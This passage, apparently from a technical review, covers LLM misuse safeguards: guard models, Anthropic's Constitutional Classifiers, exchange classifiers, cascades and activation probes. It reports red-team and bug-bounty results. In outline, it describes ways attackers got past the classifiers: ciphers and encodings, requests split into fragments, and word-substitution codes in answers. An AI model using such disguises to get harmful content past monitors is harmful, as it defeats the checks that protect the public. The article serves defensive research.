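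A guard model's policy is partly built in. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) explains that Llama Guard 4, which has 12 billion parameters, judges text by its own list of harms unless the company running it substitutes another. Substituting a list can be awkward. To test Llama Guard on rules such as "use no more than three sentences", *DynaGuard* (2025) had to invent an unsafe category called "Policy Violations" and describe any broken rule as unsafe content. Llama Guard will accept such a category, but it was trained on other things.

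### Guards that reason over a policy

Newer guard models take the policy as part of each request. OpenAI released two in October 2025, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. A company using either model supplies a policy and a text, and the model writes out its reasoning before giving a label. The company can change the policy by editing a document, without retraining the model. OpenAI based both models on an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding consistent judgments on policy-labeling tasks, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* reports.

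OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) tests the models on several policies at once and counts a text as correct only if every label is right:

| Model | Texts with every label right |
|---|---:|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the extra training | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b, without the extra training | 32.1% |

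These scores look poor partly because the standard is strict. A model that judged each of five policies correctly 85% of the time would get all five right on only about 44% of texts, if its errors were independent. The extra training clearly helped, and the 20b model matched a general model that OpenAI describes as much larger.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the models for subtle subjects, for risks with too few labeled examples to train a good classifier, and for cases where speed matters less than quality. A dedicated classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better. Reasoning is also slow, so OpenAI uses small classifiers to choose what Safety Reasoner reads, and sometimes runs it in the background while the user carries on. OpenAI also warns that the written reasoning can include invented content that doesn't reflect the policy.

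Whether reasoning improves the verdict seems to depend on the policy. NVIDIA's guard model can run with or without it, and *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) gives results for nine custom policies. The scores are F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged texts that really break the policy) with recall (the share of violations that the model flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

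| Policy | Label only | With reasoning |
|---|---:|---:|
| Safety | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Finance | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Tax | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Injection | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Game | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Public prosecutor | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Book publisher | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Language learning | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Film | 0.86 | 0.73 |

Reasoning raised five scores and lowered three, and the average was about 0.85 both with and without it. Using reasoning on every message would be hard to justify on these numbers.

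*AdaGuard* (2026) proposes selective reasoning. The model gets a list of policies with each message, predicts which will be difficult to apply, and writes reasons only for those. Its developers claim that this is as accurate as reasoning about every policy.

A guard also has to apply policies it wasn't trained on. *GSPR* (2025) trains its guard on 19 sets of categories, containing 167 policies, so that it can't simply memorize one set. *SingGuard* (2026) has a default policy covering more than 80 types of risk, and a company can narrow, extend or replace that policy at run time.

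A reasoning guard may have an advantage on encoded text because it can write out the decoded message before judging it. A guard that gives only a label has to decode the message internally. Nobody seems to have measured this advantage properly. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) found that gpt-oss-safeguard-20b did better than Llama Guard under jailbreaks when both used the same 14 categories, but the attacks it singles out rely on rewriting, persuasion and fiction. OpenAI's own jailbreak tests used the gpt-oss-safeguard models as chatbots, a use OpenAI advises against.

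| Design | Example | Parameters | To change the policy |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Small prompt classifier | PromptGuard 2 | 22 or 86 million | Retrain it |
| Guard model | Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | Replace its list of harms, or retrain it |
| Reasoning guard | gpt-oss-safeguard | About 20 or 120 billion | Edit the policy sent with each request |

### How Anthropic built its Constitutional Classifiers

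Anthropic's system of January 2025 instead uses the written rules, which Anthropic calls a constitution, to generate the training data, so the finished classifier has already learned them. The rules cover both allowed and disallowed content. For example, they allow recipes for mustard but not recipes for mustard gas.

Anthropic had trained a version of Claude to be helpful but not to refuse. This model wrote prompts for every category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removed accidental refusals. Sharma and colleagues then augmented the data by making altered copies that kept the original meaning and label. They translated and paraphrased the text, varied the system prompt, applied known jailbreaks, and combined these changes.

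The paper doesn't specify which languages or encodings the training data included, and the researchers withheld some details to protect the system. The paper mentions French and Base64 elsewhere as examples of disguised answers that the graders had to be able to read. The changes used to build test attacks included ciphers, and some of those changes overlapped with the training augmentations. The training may well have included ciphers too, but the paper doesn't establish which ones.

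The harmless examples are unusually broad. In the constitution for chemical weapons, they include the chemistry of soap and fireworks, everyday tasks such as making a sandwich, and plainly harmful requests on other subjects, such as making a fake ID. The classifier has to let those harmful requests through because it guards against only one danger, and the protected model's own training is supposed to deal with the rest. The researchers also added ordinary prompts and answers from contractors.

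The researchers tested the system without the synthetic harmless examples and found that including them improved its ability to stop jailbreaks by more than 40%. These examples are meant to limit refusals, but they also help stop attacks because a company can tolerate only so many false alarms. If a classifier gives harmless chemistry questions high scores, the company has to raise the threshold for blocking, and more attacks then score below it.

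The input classifier reads the whole prompt inside a template and predicts whether the next words should label it harmful or not harmful. Under a rule in the template, the classifier must also flag any attempt to teach the model a cipher or a new language, whatever the message's content, and any conversation too obscure to understand. This is a sensible way to handle private codes that no decoder covers, but the classifier may also flag a teacher who explains a new puzzle cipher to the model.

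To score an answer at every token, the output classifier has a small extra layer, called a value head, which converts the model's activations into a probability of harm. The training minimizes this loss:

loss = λ × L_NTP + Σ L_BCE(y, p_t)

Here y is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, and p_t is the estimate after t tokens. The sum runs over every position in the answer. L_BCE is a penalty equal to −ln(p_t) if the answer is harmful and −ln(1 − p_t) if it isn't. L_NTP is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, which stabilizes training, and λ sets its weight.

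If a harmful answer gets estimates of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9 at three successive points, the penalties are about 2.3, 0.9 and 0.1, so training pushes hardest to raise the first estimate. But harmless answers often open with the same words, and training on those lowers the estimate. The classifier does best when its score for each opening reflects how often such openings lead to harmful answers.

In use, the system stops an answer as soon as one score exceeds the threshold, so the highest score so far decides the outcome. Training on that maximum from the start can be unstable because only the highest-scoring token contributes to learning. The researchers therefore changed over gradually:

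p_t = (1 − ω) × (score at token t) + ω × (highest score so far)

The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. If the scores are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.4, the third estimate is 0.4 at the start of training, 0.55 when ω is 0.5, and 0.7 at the end.

Predicting a word worked better than a value head for both classifiers. Anthropic still used a value head for the output classifier because it made streaming simpler, giving up some accuracy for speed.

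### The prototype and its 183 attackers

Anthropic tested two versions of the system, and their results are easy to mix up.

| | Prototype | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers built from | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Subject | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons only |
| Main test | 183 active participants | 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks |
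| Main result | No universal jailbreak | Attack success of 4.4%, down from 86% |
| Effect on ordinary traffic | About 44% refused | 0.38 percentage points more refused |

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the prototype, and 183 took an active part, meaning they sent at least 15 prompts and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Participants had about two months and could earn up to $15,000 for a report. The researchers estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417, based on usage logs and participants' own estimates. The often-quoted "over 3,000 hours" is the low end of that range.

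The participants sent in 113 reports. None answered all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model, though nine reports answered more than six. When the researchers required full detail, no report answered more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports.

The participants tried encodings and text in images, but the strongest reports relied mainly on two other methods: rewording a question until it seemed harmless, and getting very long answers, which the automatic grader scored higher simply because they included more material. The researchers concluded that the grader had been the weakest part of the system.

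Even partial answers can matter if a project has only a few steps. Sharma and colleagues used a simple model in which each step succeeds 95% of the time with a detailed answer and 50% with a partial one. If an attacker gets detailed answers for 60% of steps and partial answers for the rest, the success rate per step is

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.77

For a 50-step project, the chance of completing every step falls from about 8% to about 2 in a million. But this assumes that nobody retries a failed step. People do, as the researchers acknowledge, so the true reduction is probably much smaller.

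The bigger problem is that the prototype refused 44% of ordinary traffic. A system that refused everything would also have passed this test. The result is good evidence that classifiers can resist determined people, but not that they can do so with a refusal rate a company would accept.

The researchers also replayed a tenth of the participants' prompts against different combinations of safeguards. Attacks succeeded about 16% of the time on a model with no safety training and 14% on the normal model. Adding the input classifier reduced the rate to 2%, and adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. The rates without classifiers are low because many participants had changed the meaning of their questions so much that even the model with no safety training didn't answer the original ones.

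### The later version

For the later version, Sharma and colleagues expanded the harmless part of the constitution, added training data and augmentations, and reset the thresholds. They built test attacks from published jailbreaks, methods their own testers had found, and changes to the text such as ciphers and translation. They discarded any prompt that failed to get a harmful answer from a model without safety training, so the test contained only attacks that the protected model could understand.

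Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 86% of these attacks without classifiers and 4.4% with them. With the classifiers, no single transformation worked on all ten questions. The test had 10,000 prompts, according to Sharma and colleagues' web summary.

A few attacks succeed because the system stops the answer too late. When the classifiers could judge complete answers, they blocked 96.7% of 10,000 attacks. But in 117 of the blocked cases (1.17% of all attacks), a harmful part of the answer had already reached the user before the system stopped the stream.

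Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but since the classifiers can only add refusals, the real increase is presumably small and not zero.

That figure also applies to a system that guards only against chemical weapons. When the researchers used the improved methods with the prototype's broader constitution, the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic was about 1.74%. This is far below 44% but several times 0.38%, and it is more relevant to a company worried about more than one kind of weapon.

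Chemists would notice the classifiers more than other users would. On real chatbot conversations about chemistry, the classifiers blocked 3.4% of exchanges that the model hadn't refused. They flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a general exam for language models, and 26.05% of those from the much harder GPQA. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes, which suggests the smaller ones had trouble understanding the chemistry.

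The 23.7% increase in computation is an estimate based on Anthropic's prices and a sample of 1,000 exchanges. Prompts in the sample averaged about 19,300 tokens, including earlier messages and attached text, while answers averaged about 600, so almost all the extra computation came from checking prompts. A service with short questions and long answers would have a different overhead.

### The public challenge

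From February 3 to 10, 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by the new technique. The 339 participants tried to get the model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons, spending roughly 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 exchanges.

Nobody answered all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak, that another's was borderline, and that the other two's weren't universal. It paid the four participants a total of $55,000.

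Sharma and colleagues list ciphers and encodings among the most successful strategies for getting past the output classifier. This differs from the prototype test. One possible explanation is that the new system, which refused far fewer ordinary users, also let more disguised answers through. But the challenge also had more participants and different questions, and its automatic grader gave people quick feedback that a real attacker wouldn't have. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas it could normally retrain them after spotting an attack.

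The challenge is still the best evidence about this system, because participants were attacking something close to what a company could deploy. Skilled participants took several days to find a universal jailbreak. The researchers had expected some attacks to get through and recommended using other safeguards as well. Anthropic later replaced the separate output classifier with one that also reads the prompt.

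### What augmentation buys

Augmentation can teach a detector that the same message may take many forms. The training data might include "brew the tea" in plain English and in Base64, both labeled harmless, along with harmful requests in both forms, labeled harmful. The detector then can't get every label right by treating Base64 as a warning sign, so it has to learn something about the message. Sharma and colleagues augmented both harmful and harmless examples for the prototype, which avoids the worst weakness of DecipherGuard's retraining.

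*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an openly available input classifier from the start-up Astroware AI, applies the same principle to language. It follows Anthropic's general method. Its developers put together 1,259,451 example prompts in 46 languages and used 1,227,290 of them for training. Each language appears in both harmful and harmless examples, so that writing in Zulu, for example, is not evidence of bad intent. Nearly half of the examples (47.9%) are harmless prompts that closely resemble harmful ones. For instance, a question about how investigators detect the cause of a fire shares much of its vocabulary with a request for help with arson.

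HaloGuard's developers include encodings and split-up requests among the attacks it should handle. They report that the smaller model, with 0.8 billion parameters, flags an average of 4.3% of harmless prompts and misses 9.5% of harmful ones across seven public collections. Those collections test prompt safety in general, so the averages are weak evidence of how well the model handles Base64 or ciphers. The collections also contain many borderline prompts, so a 4.3% false-positive rate is less serious here than it would be on ordinary traffic.

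The training seems to work for common encodings. In March 2026, *Trojan-Speak* reported that plain Base64 and ROT13 had a 0% bypass rate against Constitutional Classifiers. As with DecipherGuard, the classifiers may be reading the text or blocking whatever looks encoded.

It is harder to tell how far the protection extends to encodings missing from the training data. Sharma and colleagues set aside 5,681 attacks that used only methods and transformations absent from the augmentations, including some new jailbreaks. They say the system refuses more than 95% of such attacks. It is unclear how this subset relates to the 10,000 prompts in the web summary, or how many of the 5,681 attacks used a cipher.

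They also trained classifiers on different numbers of transformations and found that using more transformations generally improved detection at the same false-positive rate. Larger input classifiers had a smaller gap in performance between familiar and unfamiliar attacks. Both findings suggest that the classifiers learned something more general than a list of disguises, although the experiment on transformations used only a quarter of the usual training data.

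Output classifiers did better on the unfamiliar attacks than on the familiar ones, but this probably isn't good evidence that they can handle new attacks. The researchers chose attacks whose prompts would be new to the *input* classifier, and the answers may not have been new to the output classifier. They also thought that the unfamiliar jailbreaks damaged the protected model's answers more, which made the answers look more suspicious. A disguise that left the answers intact would be a harder test.

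"Unseen" transformations also vary in how much they differ from the training examples. A classifier trained only on Caesar shifts of three might learn to handle a shift of five, because the structure is the same. But if a private code replaces "tea" with "Tuesday", nothing in the text resembles the ciphers in the training examples. Without a list of the transformations in each set, nobody outside Anthropic can tell which kind the 95% mostly reflects. For private codes, the rule against teaching the model a cipher probably helps more than augmentation, as long as the user has to explain the code in the conversation.

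## Judging the answer together with the prompt

The rule against teaching the model a code works only if the input classifier detects the prompt that teaches the code. If it missed that prompt, the output classifier that Sharma and colleagues built read only the answer, so it received a coded message without the key.

In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues reported that attackers had found two ways to exploit this gap. They could break the request into fragments that looked harmless, or get an answer that looked harmless to anyone who hadn't read the prompt.

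### Fragments and disguised answers

Suppose a bakery's assistant must not give out cake recipes. A user scatters the words of a forbidden question through a long stock list, then asks the model to collect them and answer the question. No line of the list mentions a recipe. A good enough input classifier could catch this, but it would have to piece the question together just as the protected model does. Cunningham and colleagues call this a reconstruction attack, and their example hides the question in computer code instead of a stock list.

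They call the other method output obfuscation. The bakery's user might tell the model to write "soil" for flour, "bulbs" for eggs and "greenhouse" for oven. The answer then begins, "Mix two cups of soil with three bulbs and leave them in a hot greenhouse for forty minutes," which looks like odd gardening advice. People attacking Anthropic's system replaced the names of chemicals in this way, and also used metaphors and riddles.

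A better output classifier would help with an answer in Base64, which anyone can decode without the prompt, but not with the gardening sentence. A real gardener could get the same sentence in reply to an honest question, and a classifier that reads only answers must give both copies the same score. It either lets the recipe through or blocks the gardener's answer. More training can't fix this, because the answer doesn't contain the information needed to tell the two cases apart.

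Attackers could also combine the methods, so that each classifier received only a harmless-looking half of the exchange. The two attacks that sharply lowered Claude Opus 4's science scores were combinations of this sort, but a reader could undo the disguise in either one without the prompt. They therefore don't show how much capability a model loses when it uses a private code.

Government testers had found similar weaknesses earlier. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that staff at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute got past early classifiers with ciphers, substituted characters and requests split into harmless-looking pieces. Anthropic responded to one of their universal jailbreaks by redesigning its safeguards instead of patching that one attack. The announcement doesn't describe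 the new design, but the exchange classifier that Anthropic published four months later would be consistent with such a redesign.

The announcement also claims that improved detectors could block disguised content "regardless of encoding method". That claim was too strong, because Zhu and colleagues later got elaborate ciphers past Anthropic's detector.

### How an exchange classifier works

An exchange classifier works in three steps:

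1. It scores the prompt alone, as an input classifier would, and the system can stop there.
2. The protected model starts to answer. After each batch of tokens, the classifier scores the whole exchange again.
3. If a score passes the threshold, the system stops the answer.

Reprocessing a long prompt for every batch would take a lot of computation, so the system stores the classifier's intermediate results for the text it has already processed. Each new score then requires computation only for the new tokens.

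In the bakery example, the classifier now has both the instruction that "soil" means flour and the sentence about soil, though it still has to connect the two. An exchange classifier still lacks part of the message if the key is outside the conversation, as when a customer has taught the model a code through fine-tuning or split a task across several accounts.

Fragments become easier to detect for a different reason. The protected model often joins them in its output before it answers, so the detector doesn't have to do this difficult step itself. A question that was scattered over a stock list now appears in one place, perhaps with odd spacing between the letters. Cunningham and colleagues found that the joined text often resembles the ciphers that input classifiers learn to block.

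Anthropic's researchers found that their ordinary input classifier also worked well on exchanges, so they used it instead of training a special model and removed the separate output classifier. They note that a company could keep the output classifier as an extra layer of defense.

The checks in the new arrangement needed about 50% more computation than those in the old one, because a model the size of Claude Haiku now read the answers in place of a smaller output classifier. If the old checks had added 24% to the computation needed to run the protected model, the new ones would add about 36%.

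### Thirteen vulnerabilities against two

To compare the designs, Anthropic paid outside participants to look for universal jailbreaks in both, using eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five of the eight questions that were at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

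Participants found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in the older system in 695,000 queries (18.7 per million) and 2 in the exchange classifier in 226,000 (8.8 per million). Four of the 13 attacks got answers to all eight questions, and their finders reported spending an average of 27 hours on them. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did, and it took 100 hours.

The query totals leave out anyone whose prompts the classifiers refused 5% of the time or less, since some people may have joined for free access to Claude. Both systems had thresholds that would refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, so a stricter threshold doesn't explain the exchange classifier's better result. It also refused less live traffic, 0.038% compared with 0.073% for the other system.

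According to the paper's introduction, the exchange classifier had 2.2 times fewer vulnerabilities per attempt, although the rates in the paper give 2.1. The small counts are a much bigger problem. If both systems had been equally easy to break and the 15 discoveries had fallen at random among the queries, the exchange classifier would have had two or fewer of them about a quarter of the time. The result is in the expected direction, but it's weak evidence by itself.

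The systems also protected different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the older one and Claude Opus 4 for the exchange classifier. Cunningham and colleagues don't think this matters much, because the earlier work found that robustness depended mainly on the classifiers. But a more capable model may be better at following a complicated disguise, which would make the exchange classifier's task harder. It's unclear which system the difference favored.

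### Evidence from outside Anthropic

Other researchers have measured how much the extra context helps, though not with ciphers or private codes.

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, studied harmful tasks that a user had split into 3 to 13 innocent-looking requests to an AI agent. A monitor that read only the agent's current message caught 78.4% of the harmful conversations, while one that read the whole conversation caught 95.6%. The two monitors also had different instructions, but most of the gain seems to come from the history, because a third monitor that read the full history but judged only the agent's latest action caught 94.3%.

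These rates come with up to 10% false alarms, a hundred times Anthropic's target. A single language model wrote all the agent's messages and simulated its tools, so real conversations may be harder or easier to judge.

The answer also gives a detector much more information, because the prompt alone doesn't show which models will comply. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues sent about 6,000 prompts to seven open models. The source datasets labeled 53% of the prompts malicious, but only 8.5% got a harmful answer from any model, and just 18 prompts got one from all seven.

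They then fine-tuned five classifiers on the exchanges and tested them with and without the answers. Their main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and would be about 0.04 here for one that guessed at random. The five scored between 0.05 and 0.51 without the answers and between 0.65 and 0.89 with them. This comparison exaggerates the gain somewhat, because all five had learned from exchanges that included answers, and a classifier trained on prompts alone might have done better without them.

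The classifiers reached 85–95% of their full score after reading the first 30% of an answer. This is encouraging for a system that has to stop answers early, but nobody had disguised these answers or tried to delay the harmful part.

### Detectors that ignore the answer

A detector that is given both the prompt and the answer may not use both. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes a detector from Astroware AI, the company behind HaloGuard 1.0, that reads the prompt and then scores each token of the answer. The first version of this detector learned to judge the prompt and largely ignore the answer.

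They tested the detector on 332 prompts, each with a safe answer and an answer that became harmful partway through. It flagged only the harmful answer in 13.9% of the pairs, both answers in 45.8%, and neither in 40.4%. It never flagged only the safe answer, which a detector that was reading the answers badly would sometimes have done. On the harmful answers, its first alarm typically came 40 tokens before the harm began.

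The training data explains this. Of 144,721 harmful answers, 97.8% were harmful from the first token, so the detector could often predict the label before reading any of the answer. The developers then generated 106,043 more answers, pairing each safe answer with a harmful one to the same prompt. About half of the harmful ones started innocently. The same model had to write both answers in a pair because, in an early attempt with different writers, the detector did well on the matched pairs but barely improved elsewhere, probably because it had learned to recognize the writers' styles.

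The developers trained a copy of the detector on the new answers and averaged its parameters with those of the original. False alarms on six public test sets fell by 38%, from 1,465 to 912, and the average F1 score rose from 72.8 to 83.6. These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the developers had used the detector's mistakes on the same test sets to decide what new data to write. In an earlier round, however, the averaged model caught 47.6% of the harm that began partway through an answer, compared with 72.6% for the retrained copy alone.

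Other detectors have similar trouble. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of safety detectors in Southeast Asian languages, found that a harmful prompt could lead a detector to flag an answer without properly assessing its content. Pramod and colleagues copied their harmful conversations and changed the copies so that the agent refused at the first harmful step. With most of the models tested, even monitors told to judge the agent's actions flagged 28–48% of these copies.

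Judging only the prompt is most harmful when the text is disguised. A detector that does this will usually block an exchange if the prompt is openly harmful, though it may also block a good refusal. But if the prompt looks like a stock list, the detector finds nothing to flag, and the answer goes effectively unchecked.

Anthropic's exchange classifier could have the same weakness, because it was originally an input classifier and had no special training on exchanges. Cunningham and colleagues don't report a test with matched answers. But their exchange-only system had no other check on the output, so a classifier that ignored answers would probably have done worse than the older system. The red-team results are weak evidence, but they suggest that the classifier did use the answers.

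### Sending suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier

To reduce the extra computation, Anthropic split the work between two exchange classifiers in an arrangement called a cascade. A small classifier checks every exchange, and a larger one, which takes about three times as much computation to run, decides whether to block the exchanges that the first one flags.

The small classifier can raise many false alarms because each one uses only some computation. Suppose it flags 100,000 of a million harmless exchanges, and the larger classifier's threshold is set so that it would flag only about 1,000 of the million by itself. The system refuses an exchange only if both classifiers flag it, so it would refuse at most about 1,000 of the harmless exchanges.

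The larger classifier can't catch an attack the small one misses, because it never receives it. If the small classifier flags 98% of attacks and the larger one flags 95% of those it receives, the system stops only 93.1% of attacks. Anthropic therefore set the small classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from its internal tests. At that setting, about 10% of traffic went to the larger classifier.

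| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per million | Computation (older system = 100) | Live traffic refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |

The cascade used 5.4 times less computation than the single exchange classifier, but only part of this saving came from using two stages. The updated larger classifier alone would have cut computation threefold because it used a newer model and more efficient software. Adding the small classifier therefore accounts for a factor of about 1.8. A rough calculation from the other figures gives a slightly larger factor. If the small classifier checks every exchange using a third as much computation as the larger one, and the larger one also checks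 a tenth of exchanges, the average is 0.43 times the computation of running the larger classifier on everything, or 2.3 times less.

The cascade had the same vulnerability rate as the single exchange classifier, but the two were tested under somewhat different rules. Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old questions with their marking schemes, which should have helped the attackers. It also raised the top reward to $35,000 and paid less for attacks that answered fewer questions, so some people may not have bothered to report partial successes. On average, a high-risk vulnerability took 33 hours to find.

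Together, the two newer systems had 7 high-risk vulnerabilities in 795,000 queries, less than half the older system's rate. Under the same assumptions as before, chance alone would produce a result at least this favorable to them about 8% of the time. This strengthens the case for exchange classifiers, but the cascade also used newer models, so the improvement may not come entirely from reading the prompt and answer together.

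No participant in the bounty program found an attack that got the model behind the cascade to answer all eight questions in about as much detail as an unguarded model would. But Cunningham and colleagues say in a footnote that experts outside the program did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools.

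## Detectors that read the model's internal activations

Anthropic's cascade still ran a separate language model on every exchange. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that this small first classifier accounted for about 77% of the cascade's compute. It repeated much of the work the protected model had already done in processing the same text. A probe avoids this by using the protected model's activations, the numbers it computes anyway as it processes the prompt and generates the answer.

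### From activations to a score

A language model processes each token in a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next. The numbers come to reflect the context as well as the token, so the word "bath" can produce different activations in a message about tea leaves than in one about plumbing.

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability:

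p = σ(Wᵀψ + b)

Here ψ is the list of activations at one token, W is the list of weights, Wᵀψ is the sum of each activation multiplied by its weight, and b is a constant. The logit, z, is Wᵀψ + b. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any logit into a number between 0 and 1. Suppose there are only three activations, 2, −1 and 0.5, with weights of 1, 0.5 and 2, and b is −3. The logit is 2 − 0.5 + 1 − 3 = −0.5, so the estimated probability of harm is about 0.38. Training changes only W and b, not the protected model.

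Anthropic's probe joins the activations from every layer into one long list. This worked better than using only a few layers, and the attack success rate was about 1.4% on a collection of past jailbreak attempts.

The training labels apply to whole exchanges, but the probe has to give a score at every token so that the system can stop an answer partway through. Cunningham and colleagues changed the usual training in two ways to deal with this.

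### Averaging over 16 tokens

The first change replaces each token's logit with the average of the last 16:

z̄_t = (1/16) × (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−15))

If 15 tokens have a logit of −2 and one has a logit of 12, the average logit is −1.125, or a probability of about 0.25. The high token alone would have scored more than 0.9999. Averaging therefore prevents one high-scoring token from ending a harmless answer, while a long run of suspicious tokens still gets a high score. Windows of about 16 tokens worked best. Much longer windows let more attacks through, as did no averaging at all.

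The finished system uses a running average that gives the newest token a fixed share of the weight. This differs slightly from what the probe trained on, but the system stores only one number between tokens instead of the last 16 scores.

### Two answers with the same opening

The second change gives more weight in training to the places where the probe's score is highest:

loss = Σ w_t × L_BCE(y, σ(z̄_t))

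w_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ_s exp(z̄_s / τ)

L_BCE and y are the same penalty and label as in the training of Anthropic's older output classifier. The weights w_t sum to 1. A small τ puts nearly all the weight on the highest-scoring positions, and a very large τ weights every position equally. Anthropic set τ to 1.

Suppose the bakery's assistant, which must not give out cake recipes, writes two answers that both begin, "Baking depends on a few reactions between everyday ingredients." One goes on to give a cake recipe and is labeled "harmful", while the other explains why bread rises and is labeled "harmless". The probe gives the shared opening a logit of −4, or a 1.8% chance of harm, which is sensible because the sentence itself is harmless.

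Ordinary training would penalize the probe for this. The penalty for the opening is about 4.02 in the recipe answer and 0.02 in the bread answer, a total of 4.04. Raising the logit to 0, which means a 50% chance of harm, would cut the total to 1.39, so training pushes the probe towards that score even though the opening is harmless.

With the new weights, the probe can leave its score for the opening unchanged. In a simplified case, each answer has just two positions, the opening and the rest. If the recipe gets a logit of 3, the opening of that answer has a weight of only 0.0009 and adds less than 0.004 to the loss. But if the explanation about bread wrongly gets a logit of 3, that position has nearly all the weight and a penalty of about 3.05. Penalizing false alarms this heavily makes sense because one high score is enough to stop an answer.

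Each change reduced the number of successful attacks on its own, and using both worked best. The combination also did better than the older classifier's method, which gradually shifted training towards the highest score so far.

### What a probe costs

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the cost with Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. By their figures, the version with 27 billion parameters has 46 layers with 4,096 activations each. A probe on every layer needs one multiplication and one addition per activation:

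2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token

A separate classifier built on the version with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many as the probe. The probe adds very little computation compared with running the protected model. But only whoever runs the model has access to its activations, so a firm that rents a closed model can't add a probe itself.

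### Why probes and text classifiers make different mistakes

Anthropic compared a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with the two text classifiers from its cascade, using about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to break its systems. The training data included no exchanges from these people, and Anthropic set each detector's threshold so that it would flag 0.1% of WildChat. The probe stopped more attacks than the smaller text classifier and almost as many as the larger one, built from Haiku 4.5. The probe also flagged more harmless science questions.

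A weighted average of the probe's logit and the larger classifier's did much better than either alone. Combining the two text classifiers helped less, even though running both takes more compute. The researchers chose the weights on the test exchanges, which usually makes results look better than they are, but equal weights did nearly as well.

Averaging helps most when detectors make different mistakes. The probe's and the larger classifier's rankings of the exchanges were less alike than those of the two text classifiers. A likely reason is that each text classifier interprets the text itself, using a smaller model than the one it guards, while the probe applies only a weighted sum to the protected model's interpretation. A text classifier may therefore fail to understand disguised text that the protected model has decoded, while a probe may react to a sensitive word in a harmless sentence.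 Anthropic's comparison shows that the detectors disagree but does not establish why.

Google DeepMind's results support the same conclusion. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They also asked Flash itself to classify the same prompts. The table shows the share of attacks that each method missed.

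| Type of attack | Simple linear probe | DeepMind's chosen probe | Flash, asked directly |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Requests with a known jailbreak added | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Requests rewritten as part of a story | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Requests inside very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |

The chosen probe was better on known jailbreaks, and Flash was better on stories. In a combined system, the probe decided the clear cases and Flash decided the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total. The combined system had a lower error rate than either alone, though the margins of error were wide. Google has since added probes for cyber misuse to public versions of Gemini.

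Probes can be too sensitive to particular words. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a novelist who wanted help naming a fictional disease. A probe trained by Anthropic's method flagged the request because one suggested name was based on Ebola. Some of the researchers also worked on Anthropic's probe.

Their alternative trains the probe on the average of the eight highest-scoring windows in an exchange, so that no single window determines the result. It also penalizes uneven scores in harmless exchanges. However, the printed formula lets the windows overlap, so one very high-scoring token could still raise all eight.

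On biology conversations with Llama 3.1, the alternative raised the log-space AUROC from 65.35% to 82.15%. This metric covers only false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10% and gives extra weight to the lowest ones, which makes it more useful to a company than ordinary AUROC. A text classifier fine-tuned from the same model scored 82.40%. Both kinds of detector did worse on harmless prompts that mentioned dangerous diseases, and most of the probes misclassified questions about a computer game in which the player spreads a virus.

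### The production system

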